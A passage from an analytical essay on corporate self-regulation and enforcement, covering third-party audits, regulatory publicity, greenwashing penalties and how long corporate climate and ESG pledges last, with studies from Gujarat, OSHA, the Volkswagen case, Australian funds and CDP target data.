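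The reform answered the main criticism of the code, but the evidence so far is that it changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions compared with those of non-members. Accidents were the outcome that mattered most after Bhopal. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how often members had accidents or how serious they were, though accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

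The way certification works may explain this. The company hires and pays the certifier, much as a clothing factory or its customer pays for a social audit. The certifier checks whether the company has a system for setting targets and reviewing progress, the kind of checking Power described in *The Audit Society*. A plant could have an excellent system and still pollute as much as before.

The American nuclear industry also regulates itself, apparently with more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run nuclear power stations set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect them. King and Lenox, drawing on research by Joseph Rees, report that the institute has twice passed its assessment of a station to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called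 the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The chemical association had no comparable regulator behind it. But the nuclear industry also has fewer companies and less competition between them, which may explain some of its success.

### Promises to self-police

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how a regulator's presence in the background affects whether companies keep their own promises. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered to waive or reduce fines for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A plant that accepts the offer is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel examined which plants kept that promise, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act.

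Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

The findings on surveillance and threats may differ, even though both put pressure on a plant, because a promise can be enough to end a threat. That may be mainly what the company wants, and the Harkin–Engel Protocol achieved it for the chocolate companies. Regular inspection continues after the promise, so a plant gains less by promising and then doing nothing. Inspection also helps people inside the company who want it to obey the law, because they can point out that somebody will check.

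The finding about poor records is a problem for voluntary codes in general. The companies that most need to improve are the least likely to keep a promise to do so, and in the chemical industry, dirtier companies were also more likely to join the voluntary code.

Short and Toffel did not decide which plants regulators inspected, and the plants chose whether to make the promise, so plants under heavy surveillance may have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning plants to different rules.

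### Who chose the auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. It could use the same auditing firm for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

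*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Plants under the ordinary rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their figures.

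To find out, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to take the same measurements soon after the auditors had visited. For particulate air pollution, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants under the ordinary rules were within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The Gujarat researchers could compare two sets of measurements, whereas Kuruvilla's team had to infer deception in factory audits from inconsistent paperwork.

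For about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning the plant.
- In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

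Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, because auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, so a typical plant could have made a cut that large and still been breaking the law, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference also came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect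 shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had ordered water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of the plants. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest audit was less of a threat to plants only slightly over it.

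Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure their separate effects. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay is no use if a plant can still bribe the auditor without risk, and rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win work. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

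### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The audit reports in Gujarat went to the regulator, so the plants there changed without publicity. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, tried publicity. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* describes how, from 2009, OSHA sent a press release to local media and the industry's trade publications whenever it fined an employer $40,000 or more.

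The cutoff made it possible to measure the press releases' effect. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but only the first would appear in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to study how other workplaces reacted. After a release, they complied with the safety rules substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

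Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. Workers who read that a nearby factory has been removing its machine guards may start checking their own, and they can complain, organise or leave. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on workers hearing the news and being able to act on it. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

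The study shows that publicity about one employer deterred violations by others, which is useful to know if the aim is to improve an industry. It is weaker evidence of how the employer named in the press release will behave afterward.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress required publicly traded companies to include the safety records of their American mines in their financial reports. For each mine, they had to state the number of serious violations, the fines inspectors had proposed and any deaths. They also had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector ordered miners to leave an area because of imminent danger.

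The government had already been publishing these records on a website, so the law revealed almost nothing new. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used this to estimate the effect of showing already public facts to a different audience. It compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines, before and after the law. Government inspectors visited both groups, and they visited underground mines at least four times a year.

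At the listed companies' mines, violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies gave up some production for safety. Christensen and colleagues think greater awareness of the records probably explains these changes. Executives knew that investors who would not have searched a mine inspectorate's website now saw the violations in the companies' financial reports.

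A company can conceal a minor injury, but it has less control over what a government inspector writes down, so the fall in violations makes the fall in injuries easier to believe. A possible weakness is that the disaster at Upper Big Branch, which belonged to the listed company Massey Energy, may have frightened other listed mine owners more than private ones, regardless of what they had to put in their reports.

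### Why publicity worked here

The three studies that come closest to isolating a cause differ from Responsible Care in almost every respect:

| Scheme | Who looks | Who pays | What is published | What penalty follows | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | The company | No independent findings; self-assessments go to the trade association | Expulsion in theory, never used | No sign that members cut pollution faster |
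| Gujarat experiment | Auditors assigned at random, with a fifth of readings rechecked | A central fund | Nothing; reports go to the plant and the regulator | Fines, closure, or loss of water and electricity | False reports of compliance fell 80 per cent; pollution fell 0.21 standard deviations |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | The government | The employer's name and violations, sent to local and trade press | A fine, and possible trouble with workers | Other workplaces complied more and had fewer injuries |
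| Mine-safety disclosure | Government inspectors | The government | Each mine's violations, in reports to investors | Fines and orders to clear the mine, and possible trouble with investors | Violations fell 11 per cent and injuries 13 per cent |

Publicity had much less effect in the cocoa industry and at Wells Fargo. It had more effect on the workplaces and mines partly because a government inspector had already established the facts. Ghana's cocoa regulator could reject the draft figures on child labour. An employer can appeal against a fine, but will find it harder to dismiss an official finding that a particular machine had no guard on a particular day.

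The news also reached people the company needed. An employer depends on its workers every day, and a listed mining company depends on its investors. The share-price studies of false accounts and pollution fit this pattern. Publicity about harm to distant strangers affects a company only if customers or politicians act, and they may not care enough to do so.

Employers could also work out in advance what would put them in the newspaper, because OSHA followed a fixed rule and every listed mine owner had to report every quarter. Fixed rules like these make publicity a risk for obscure companies too. Campaigners, by contrast, usually have to choose a few famous targets, such as Nike, so an obscure supplier can reasonably expect that nobody will write about it.

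The changes were also fairly cheap. Fitting a guard to a machine costs little compared with an injury, and output per worker in the mines fell by less than 1 per cent. These studies provide no evidence that a company would abandon its main source of profit because of a press release.

In Gujarat, accurate inspection worked without publicity because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than the cleaning. If the regulator had lacked that power, the new auditors might only have produced a more accurate record of the pollution. Evaluators inside AI companies face the same risk if nobody has to act on their findings.

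## Greenwashing enforcement: whether penalties produce honesty or silence

The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had to pollute less to satisfy the regulator. Companies that face penalties for greenwashing (environmental claims that make a company or product look better than it is) have an easier option. Instead of changing their conduct to match the claim, they can drop the claim and carry on as before.

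### How a voluntary claim becomes enforceable

Most countries forbid businesses to mislead buyers and investors, even in claims that no law requires them to make, such as that a fund is ethical or an engine is clean. In Australia, for example, a company breaks the law if it makes false or misleading statements about the quality or benefits of a financial product. Whether it meant to mislead affects the size of the penalty.

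The regulator doesn't have to show that anybody lost money. In its case against the fund manager Vanguard, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) argued instead that investors had lost the chance to invest according to their values (judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)*, O'Bryan, 2024).

A pledge with no enforcement clause can therefore still lead to a court case. But the law requires only that an organization's statements match its conduct. A fund can legally hold coal shares and say so, and a company can legally make no pledge at all.

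Vague wording also offers some protection. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that explicitly false claims are relatively rare because of the legal risk, and that managers can use ambiguous language instead. Promises about the future are hard to test, and companies that miss their climate targets are seldom penalized.

### Who goes quiet under threat

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents an economic model of how companies respond when an activist might expose them. The companies in the model greenwash without lying, by publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Between 1995 and 2003, a group of American electric utilities did the same under a voluntary government programme, reporting cuts in greenhouse gases while their total emissions rose. This was legal because the programme let them report only their successful projects.

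In the model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may not learn how each one went, and can publish or withhold whatever he knows. Investors use the published results and the company's reputation to guess the rest. If the company reports one success and nothing else, an activist investigates and, if it finds a hidden failure, punishes the company, perhaps by organising a boycott.

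The threat matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He can publish both, publish the success alone, or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty for publishing the success alone with the most that hiding the failure could be worth:

η = αP / (u − d)

α is the chance that the activist catches and punishes the company, P is the cost of the punishment, u is the value of a success and d is the value of a failure. Every company with a mixed record greenwashes if η is zero, and none does once η reaches 1.

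Companies that stop greenwashing either disclose both successes and failures or say nothing, depending on their reputation. If investors expect a company to do badly, reporting a success helps it and reporting a failure does it little harm, so it reports both. If they expect it to do well, it gains little by reporting a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it says nothing. Greenwashing survives modest penalties mainly among companies with middling reputations.

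When the penalty is high enough to stop greenwashing, companies go quiet if investors give each activity more than a 1/(2 − θ) chance of success, and disclose candidly if the chance is lower. Here θ is the chance that the manager knows how a given activity went. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 67 per cent; if θ is 0.9, it is 91 per cent. The threshold rises because investors are more likely to suspect a silent manager of hiding something if the manager is well informed. For this reason Lyon and Maxwell favour policies that encourage companies to set up internal systems for measuring their environmental impact.

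The model explains which companies stop talking, but it assumes their environmental performance is fixed. Companies in the model cannot respond to the threat of penalties by polluting less, so it cannot show whether penalties reduce pollution. To show that, the model would also have to let companies pay to make their claims true.

### A worked example

Suppose the battery maker and a rival each want to advertise that their factory runs entirely on renewable electricity. The claim would bring either company an extra $10 million, and staying silent would earn it nothing. The battery maker could buy the electricity for $6 million, so a true claim would earn it $4 million. The rival is in a region with little wind or sun and would have to pay $12 million, so a true claim would lose it $2 million.

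A hollow claim earns $10 million minus the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fines and lost business that would follow:

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Hollow claim earns | Battery maker's best choice | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20m | $1m | $9m | Hollow claim | Hollow claim |
| 20% | $20m | $4m | $6m | Hollow claim | Hollow claim |
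| 20% | $40m | $8m | $2m | True claim | Hollow claim |
| 40% | $40m | $16m | −$6m | True claim | Silence |

Doubling the penalty from $20 million to $40 million makes the battery maker honest, but the rival keeps making its false claim. If the chance of detection also doubles, the rival drops the claim. No penalty would make the rival buy renewable electricity, because doing so would cost more than the claim is worth.

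Now suppose that proving a claim in court costs $5 million. Making the true claim would then lose the battery maker $1 million, so under the strictest enforcement it would stay silent too. It might also stop buying renewable electricity, since it could no longer profit from advertising that it does.

Alternatively, suppose proof is free but either company can say it is "committed to cleaner energy", a claim that is too vague to disprove and brings in $3 million. The battery maker would keep its true claim, but the rival would choose the vague one over silence. Strict enforcement can therefore produce honesty, silence or vaguer claims, depending on the cost of making a claim true, the cost of proving it, and how well vague claims sell.

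### Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean, but software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests that revealed high emissions from Volkswagen diesels. Volkswagen told regulators the cause was technical problems, and in December it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

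Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion that included buying back cars. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion worldwide. It stopped selling new diesel cars in the United States, and so stopped making the claim about them.

In 2017, European regulators began testing new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory, and later diesels emit far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving. The road test probably contributed more to this than the fines did, because car makers could no longer pass by controlling pollution only in the laboratory.

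### DWS and the size of its green portfolio

DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, called itself a leader in ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance factors into account. In August 2021 its former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, alleged that its annual report had overstated how much client money it invested this way. Later that month, DWS's shares fell by almost 14 per cent in a day on news of an American investigation. Police raided its offices in May 2022, and the chief executive resigned the next day, according to ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing*.

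In its annual report for 2020, DWS described €459 billion of its assets as "ESG integrated". In the next one, published in March 2022, it counted €115 billion of ESG assets. DWS had adopted a narrower definition, so the fall does not mean that it sold any assets.

In September 2023 DWS agreed to pay $19 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), which also covers an unrelated case, DWS did not adequately carry out parts of its ESG policy from 2018 to late 2021. An SEC official said that investment advisers must ensure "that their actions conform to their words".

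Prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025. They found that it had misled investors until the end of January 2023 (ESG Post, *German asset manager DWS fined €25 million for greenwashing claims*). If they are right, the misleading claims continued for about 17 months after Fixler spoke out, despite the fall in the share price, the raid and the resignation.

DWS accepted the German fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant", according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). It also said it had improved its internal documentation and controls. Outsiders can confirm that DWS now claims less. The improvements may also have brought its investing closer to its policy, but the evidence for that is the company's own statement.

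### Three Australian funds

Mercer, a pension provider, marketed its "Sustainable Plus" options to people who were "deeply committed to sustainability" and told them that the options excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels. According to ASIC (2024), the options held shares in 49 companies from those industries, including Heineken, Glencore and the casino operator Crown Resorts. Mercer admitted that it had misled customers, and in August 2024 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million. According to the notice that the court made Mercer publish, the breach ended on 1 March 2023, just after ASIC sued. The notice leaves out whether Mercer had sold the shares or changed its website.

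Active Super, another pension fund, told members there was "no way" it would invest in tobacco or gambling, and that Russian investments were "out". But it held shares in the casino company SkyCity and the Russian gas company Gazprom. Some of these holdings were indirect, through funds managed by other companies, and Active Super argued that members would understand the difference. The judge disagreed and later said Active Super had run "a host of contrived arguments", according to ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025). By the time of the penalty in March 2025, Active Super had merged into another fund, Vision Super. A Vision Super spokesman said the penalty related to "historical issues", as Insurance Journal's *Australian Pension Fund Fined A$10.5 Million for Greenwashing* (2025) reports.

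Vanguard said its "Ethically Conscious" bond fund excluded companies with significant business in fossil fuels, alcohol and several other industries, but nobody had checked the issuers of about 74 per cent of the fund's holdings by value. Vanguard found the problem itself and reported it to ASIC in early 2021. It told Bragg (2023), in *Vanguard in hot water with ASIC again over alleged greenwashing*, that it had managed the fund in line with its index and that the description had not been detailed enough.

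Vanguard's remedy was to describe the fund better. In February 2021 it warned investors that bonds from unchecked issuers "may still be contained" in the fund (quoted in Tranter, Spain and colleagues, 2023, *Peeking behind the screen*). The fund kept "Ethically Conscious" in its name.

Vanguard seems to have lost few customers over the correction. Its analyst examined daily withdrawals in the first half of 2021 and found no material increase that he could attribute to the disclosures. Vanguard argued that the misstatements had therefore not been significant to investors. Another possibility is that few investors read the disclosures, which were in a supplement to a document they had probably only skimmed. Either way, a company has little reason to do anything more expensive if it can keep its customers and its investments by adding a warning.

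In September 2024, more than three and a half years after the correction, the court ordered Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million, mainly to deter it and others from similar conduct. The legal maximum was about A$25.6 million for each of six product documents from 2020. But the penalty was only about 4 per cent of the Australian company's revenue that year.

### Corrections without a court case

Most companies that ASIC challenged never went to court. Between July 2022 and June 2024, it started three court cases, issued 19 infringement notices (small fines) and obtained 60 corrections to what companies had published. ASIC (2024), a review of its later work, describes 27 corrections, all of them changes to what companies said. For example, a chemicals company replaced "zero carbon" with "net zero carbon", a mining company changed "will" to "intends to", and a pension trustee clarified that it did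 not consider ESG factors when choosing investments.

Accurate descriptions can help investors make better decisions, and protecting investors is ASIC's job. But none of the 27 examples mentions a company selling an investment or changing how it operates, though some companies may have done so without ASIC reporting it.

The threat of enforcement may also be fading. RSM's *ASIC enforcement priorities for 2026* shows that greenwashing was on ASIC's list for 2025 but not for 2026, and it is also missing from ASIC's list for 2027. But ASIC's deputy chair said the regulator remained alert to deceptive claims. In the United States, the SEC disbanded its climate and ESG task force in 2024. In the worked example, the rival would make its hollow claim again if the chance of detection fell from 40 to 20 per cent.

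### Canada's law and the Pathways Alliance

In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to require companies to substantiate their environmental claims. Companies had to support claims about their whole business, such as being on course for net zero, with an "internationally recognized methodology", which the Act did not define. Penalties could reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. A year later, private groups gained the right to ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases.

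The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, had advertised a plan to reach net zero emissions from their operations by 2050. As the law came into force, the group removed all the content from its website and social media, citing uncertainty about what the law required. The companies had not yet made a final decision to build the carbon capture network the plan depended on. Their silence could mean that the plan was hollow, or that they thought it was sound but weren't sure they could prove it.

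Royal Bank of Canada gave a fuller explanation when it dropped its C$500 billion sustainable finance target in April 2025. It cited the law, but also said a review had found that it might not have measured some of this finance appropriately. The threat of liability apparently led the bank to examine its own figures more closely, even though it then withdrew the target.

In November 2025 the Canadian government proposed removing the methodology requirement and private groups' right to bring greenwashing cases. It argued that the law had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The government was using the companies' silence as a reason to weaken the law, which gives an industry that dislikes such a law another reason to stop talking about its environmental efforts.

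### What European funds did about their names

European regulators tried to define what a claim must mean. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a fund with an environmental or social term in its name must use at least 80 per cent of its investments to pursue environmental or social aims. If the name includes "ESG" or "sustainable", the fund must also avoid certain companies, including those that earn 1 per cent or more of their revenue from coal or 10 per cent or more from oil. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

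A fund called "Sustainable Europe" that held oil shares could sell them, or it could keep them and change its name to "Select Europe". It could also use the word "transition" in its name, which funds can do without excluding fossil fuels. By mid-2025, more than a thousand European funds had changed their names.

ESMA examined notices to investors from 25 large fund managers and published the results in December 2025. Nearly two thirds of the funds had changed their names, most often by removing or replacing an ESG term, and more than half had strengthened the sustainability rules in their investment policies. Funds with more fossil fuel holdings were more likely to drop the term, while those that kept it tended to reduce such holdings.

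Much as in the worked example, companies keep a claim when they can easily make it true and drop it otherwise. Savers benefit in both cases because fund names are now more informative. The effect on coal and oil producers is less clear, since another investor buys any share that a fund sells.

EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, extends this approach to consumer goods. It bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. It also prohibits calling a product carbon neutral based on offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. A company that advertises a future environmental target must publish a detailed plan and have an independent expert check its progress regularly. After ten weeks, it is too early to tell how many companies will write a plan rather than delete the target.

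A companion proposal, the Green Claims Directive, which has not become law, would require companies to have environmental claims independently verified before using them. Negotiations stopped in June 2025, when the European Commission announced it intended to withdraw the proposal amid complaints about the burden on very small businesses.

### How common greenhushing is

Greenhushing, or going quiet to avoid challenge, is hard to measure because it leaves no statements to count. Many of the figures come from consultancies. In 2022 South Pole, which sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed 1,200 companies with climate targets and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise those targets beyond the minimum. The survey measured intentions, and South Pole's business depends partly on companies wanting to talk about climate.

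Fewer companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mentioned "ESG" on their earnings calls after 2021, but nearly all still publish sustainability reports. FactSet, a financial data company, counted 156 that mentioned it on calls for the last quarter of 2021 and 61 for the second quarter of 2023. The number of companies that report environmental data through CDP, a nonprofit, rose from fewer than 10,000 in 2020 to more than 22,000 in 2024, partly because customers and investors ask for it.

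American companies have therefore dropped a word more readily than they have stopped publishing figures. They may fear greenwashing cases, but Republican politicians were also attacking ESG investing over the same period, so a company might avoid the word to escape criticism from people who think companies do too much for the environment.

A better measure would compare what companies do with what they say. Xavier Font and colleagues did this in a 2017 study of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District. They found that the businesses publicised only 30 per cent of their sustainability measures, mainly to avoid making guests feel guilty or worry about their comfort. The study shows that companies do keep quiet about real achievements, but they may do so without the threat of a penalty.

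The timing of the Pathways Alliance's withdrawal is the clearest sign so far that enforcement causes silence. Aligiannis (2026), in *And the record greenwashing penalty goes to…*, thinks Australian companies are probably removing ESG claims to avoid scrutiny, but this is a lawyer's opinion rather than a count of removed claims.

Buyers are better off if penalties make hollow claims disappear, but losing true claims would deprive careful companies of their reward. Campaigners would also lose text they could quote to demand more, which is how they pressed the banks that signed the Equator Principles.

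### What changed, and when

| Claim | What changed | Penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen: clean diesels | US sales of new diesels stopped in September 2015 | From 2016 | Withdrawn |
| DWS: a leader in ESG | Green assets recounted in March 2022; misleading claims ended in January 2023 | September 2023 and April 2025 | Reworded |
| Vanguard: issuers screened | Warning added in February 2021 | September 2024 | Reworded |
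| Mercer: three industries excluded | Breach ended in March 2023 | August 2024 | Unclear |
| Active Super: "no way" | Breach ended in June 2023 | March 2025 | Unclear; the fund has merged |
| Pathways Alliance: net zero by 2050 | Website emptied in June 2024 | None | Withdrawn |
| European funds: "ESG" or "sustainable" | New names or new holdings, mostly by May 2025 | None | Some withdrawn or reworded, some made real |

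None of these claims persisted unchanged, but the list includes only cases where regulators or legislators acted. It leaves out companies whose hollow claims nobody has challenged.

The companies that paid penalties had all stopped making the claim, or corrected it, before the final penalty, in Vanguard's case more than three years before. The prospect of a case therefore seems to matter more than the fine, at least for the company concerned. Publicity had less effect on DWS. Frankfurt prosecutors found that it was still misleading investors well over a year after Fixler's allegations.

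The best evidence of claims becoming true comes from the European funds, where the guidelines specified what a fund must hold to use a given word in its name and set a deadline for managers to comply. A manager with few oil shares could keep a valuable name by selling them, but an oil sands company has no comparably cheap way to make a net-zero promise true.

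## CSR and ESG pledges: how long they last and what ends them

Regulators or legislators stepped in over every greenwashing claim in the last section. Most company pledges on corporate social responsibility (CSR) or ESG never attract such attention, yet many end anyway. A company may drop a pledge because someone has shown that it is hollow, or because it now costs more than it brings in. These explanations overlap, since exposure can make a pledge unprofitable. But if exposure is the main cause, pledges that companies honor should outlast hollow ones, whereas if cost is the main cause, a pledge that works can end just as easily.

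### What happened to climate targets for 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP, the environmental reporting nonprofit, that they would cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study included only major targets, which ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

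| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target counted as disappeared if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target without disclosing its outcome. The pandemic explains few of these disappearances, because only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives an example of each of the two main reasons. The airline Finnair was far behind on its target, admitted in its 2019 report that it would probably miss it, and then did not report the outcome. The car maker Hyundai replaced its 2020 target with new ones for 2030 and 2050. Among the companies whose targets had disappeared and whose results could be worked out from their published emissions, 63 per cent would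 have missed their targets. The other 37 per cent met theirs after they had stopped mentioning them.

Companies seldom publicized their missed targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had already admitted them. They found no press coverage of any of the 320 disappearances.

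They also found no significant change in share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after a company missed its target. With only 88 missed targets to study, they could have overlooked a small penalty. But announcing a target had brought companies slightly better coverage and ratings, with one agency's environmental scores rising by about 2 per cent and another's by about 4 per cent.

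Publicity may have hurt FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares fell by about 4 and 6 per cent respectively, relative to the market, around the time of the articles, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, companies are worse off for being candid, because those that let their targets disappear avoid such articles.

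Targets disappeared at 34 per cent of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that where more people are checking, dropping a target may be less damaging than missing it, which would be a form of greenhushing. Alternatively, since all the outcomes are self-reported, companies in the other countries may more often have claimed success they had not earned.

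### The half-life of a climate target

These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast companies abandon targets. Jiang and colleagues do not give the average length of a target, but the average goal was a cut of 23.8 per cent and companies promised about 3 per cent a year, which implies roughly eight years. Suppose that every target ran for eight years and was equally likely to disappear in each of them. Since 721 of the 1,041 companies reported an outcome, the yearly rate of disappearance r is:

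r = 1 − (721 / 1,041)^(1/8) ≈ 0.045

The half-life, the time it would take for half the targets to disappear, is then:

ln 2 / −ln(1 − r) ≈ 15 years

So about 4.5 per cent of targets disappeared each year. At that rate, three quarters of the pledges companies made in 2020 for 2050 would disappear before they fell due.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The eight years start at the base year against which a company measures its cuts, but many companies announced their targets later. If the average target was public for only five years, the rate rises to 7 per cent and the half-life falls to about nine years. The rate may also change as a deadline approaches. A company can keep a 2050 pledge on its website for decades before anyone can say it has failed.

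The sample probably makes targets look more durable than they are. It excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP, and companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other reporting companies. A company that dropped one target but met another also counts as a success.

The calculation describes how often companies abandon a target when hardly anyone is watching. It doesn't measure how long a hollow promise survives exposure, because for nearly all these companies nobody published evidence that the target was in trouble. It also counts Hyundai, which set new targets, the same as Finnair, which gave up.

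### The Business Roundtable's statement on corporate purpose

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a widely watched Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation. In it, 181 chief executives committed themselves to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement replaced a 1997 declaration, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *In shocking reversal, Big Business puts the shareholder value myth* (2019), that managers and directors owed their "paramount duty" to stockholders.

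Critics attacked the pledge almost at once. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "empty words", Fortune (2020) reported on its first anniversary. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) tested the criticism by reading more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed. They reasoned that if the companies meant what they had signed, the change should appear in the documents that set out whose interests directors serve.

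The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose hardly changed how its signatories described their own purpose. Over the next two years, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, but only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said outright that signing did not require them to change anything. An earlier survey by Bebchuk and Tallarita had found that chief executives generally signed without asking their boards, although boards normally approve major decisions.

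The Business Roundtable replies that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way and that the statement merely put it into words. If so, there was little to amend. But a promise that requires no change from the people making it also gives employees and suppliers nothing new to rely on.

Governing documents are only an indirect test of conduct, since a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had better ESG scores, but they already had them when they signed. The statement may have attracted companies that behaved somewhat better without making any of them improve.

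The statement was still in place in August 2024, more than four years after Bebchuk and Tallarita first published evidence against it. That month the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), a conservative group of state treasurers and other officials, attacked the Roundtable over it, this time for demoting shareholders. Keeping it required very little of the companies, and withdrawing it would have made news.

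### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The United Nations Environment Programme helped to set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Its 43 founding banks promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It then fell apart in less than a year:

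| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
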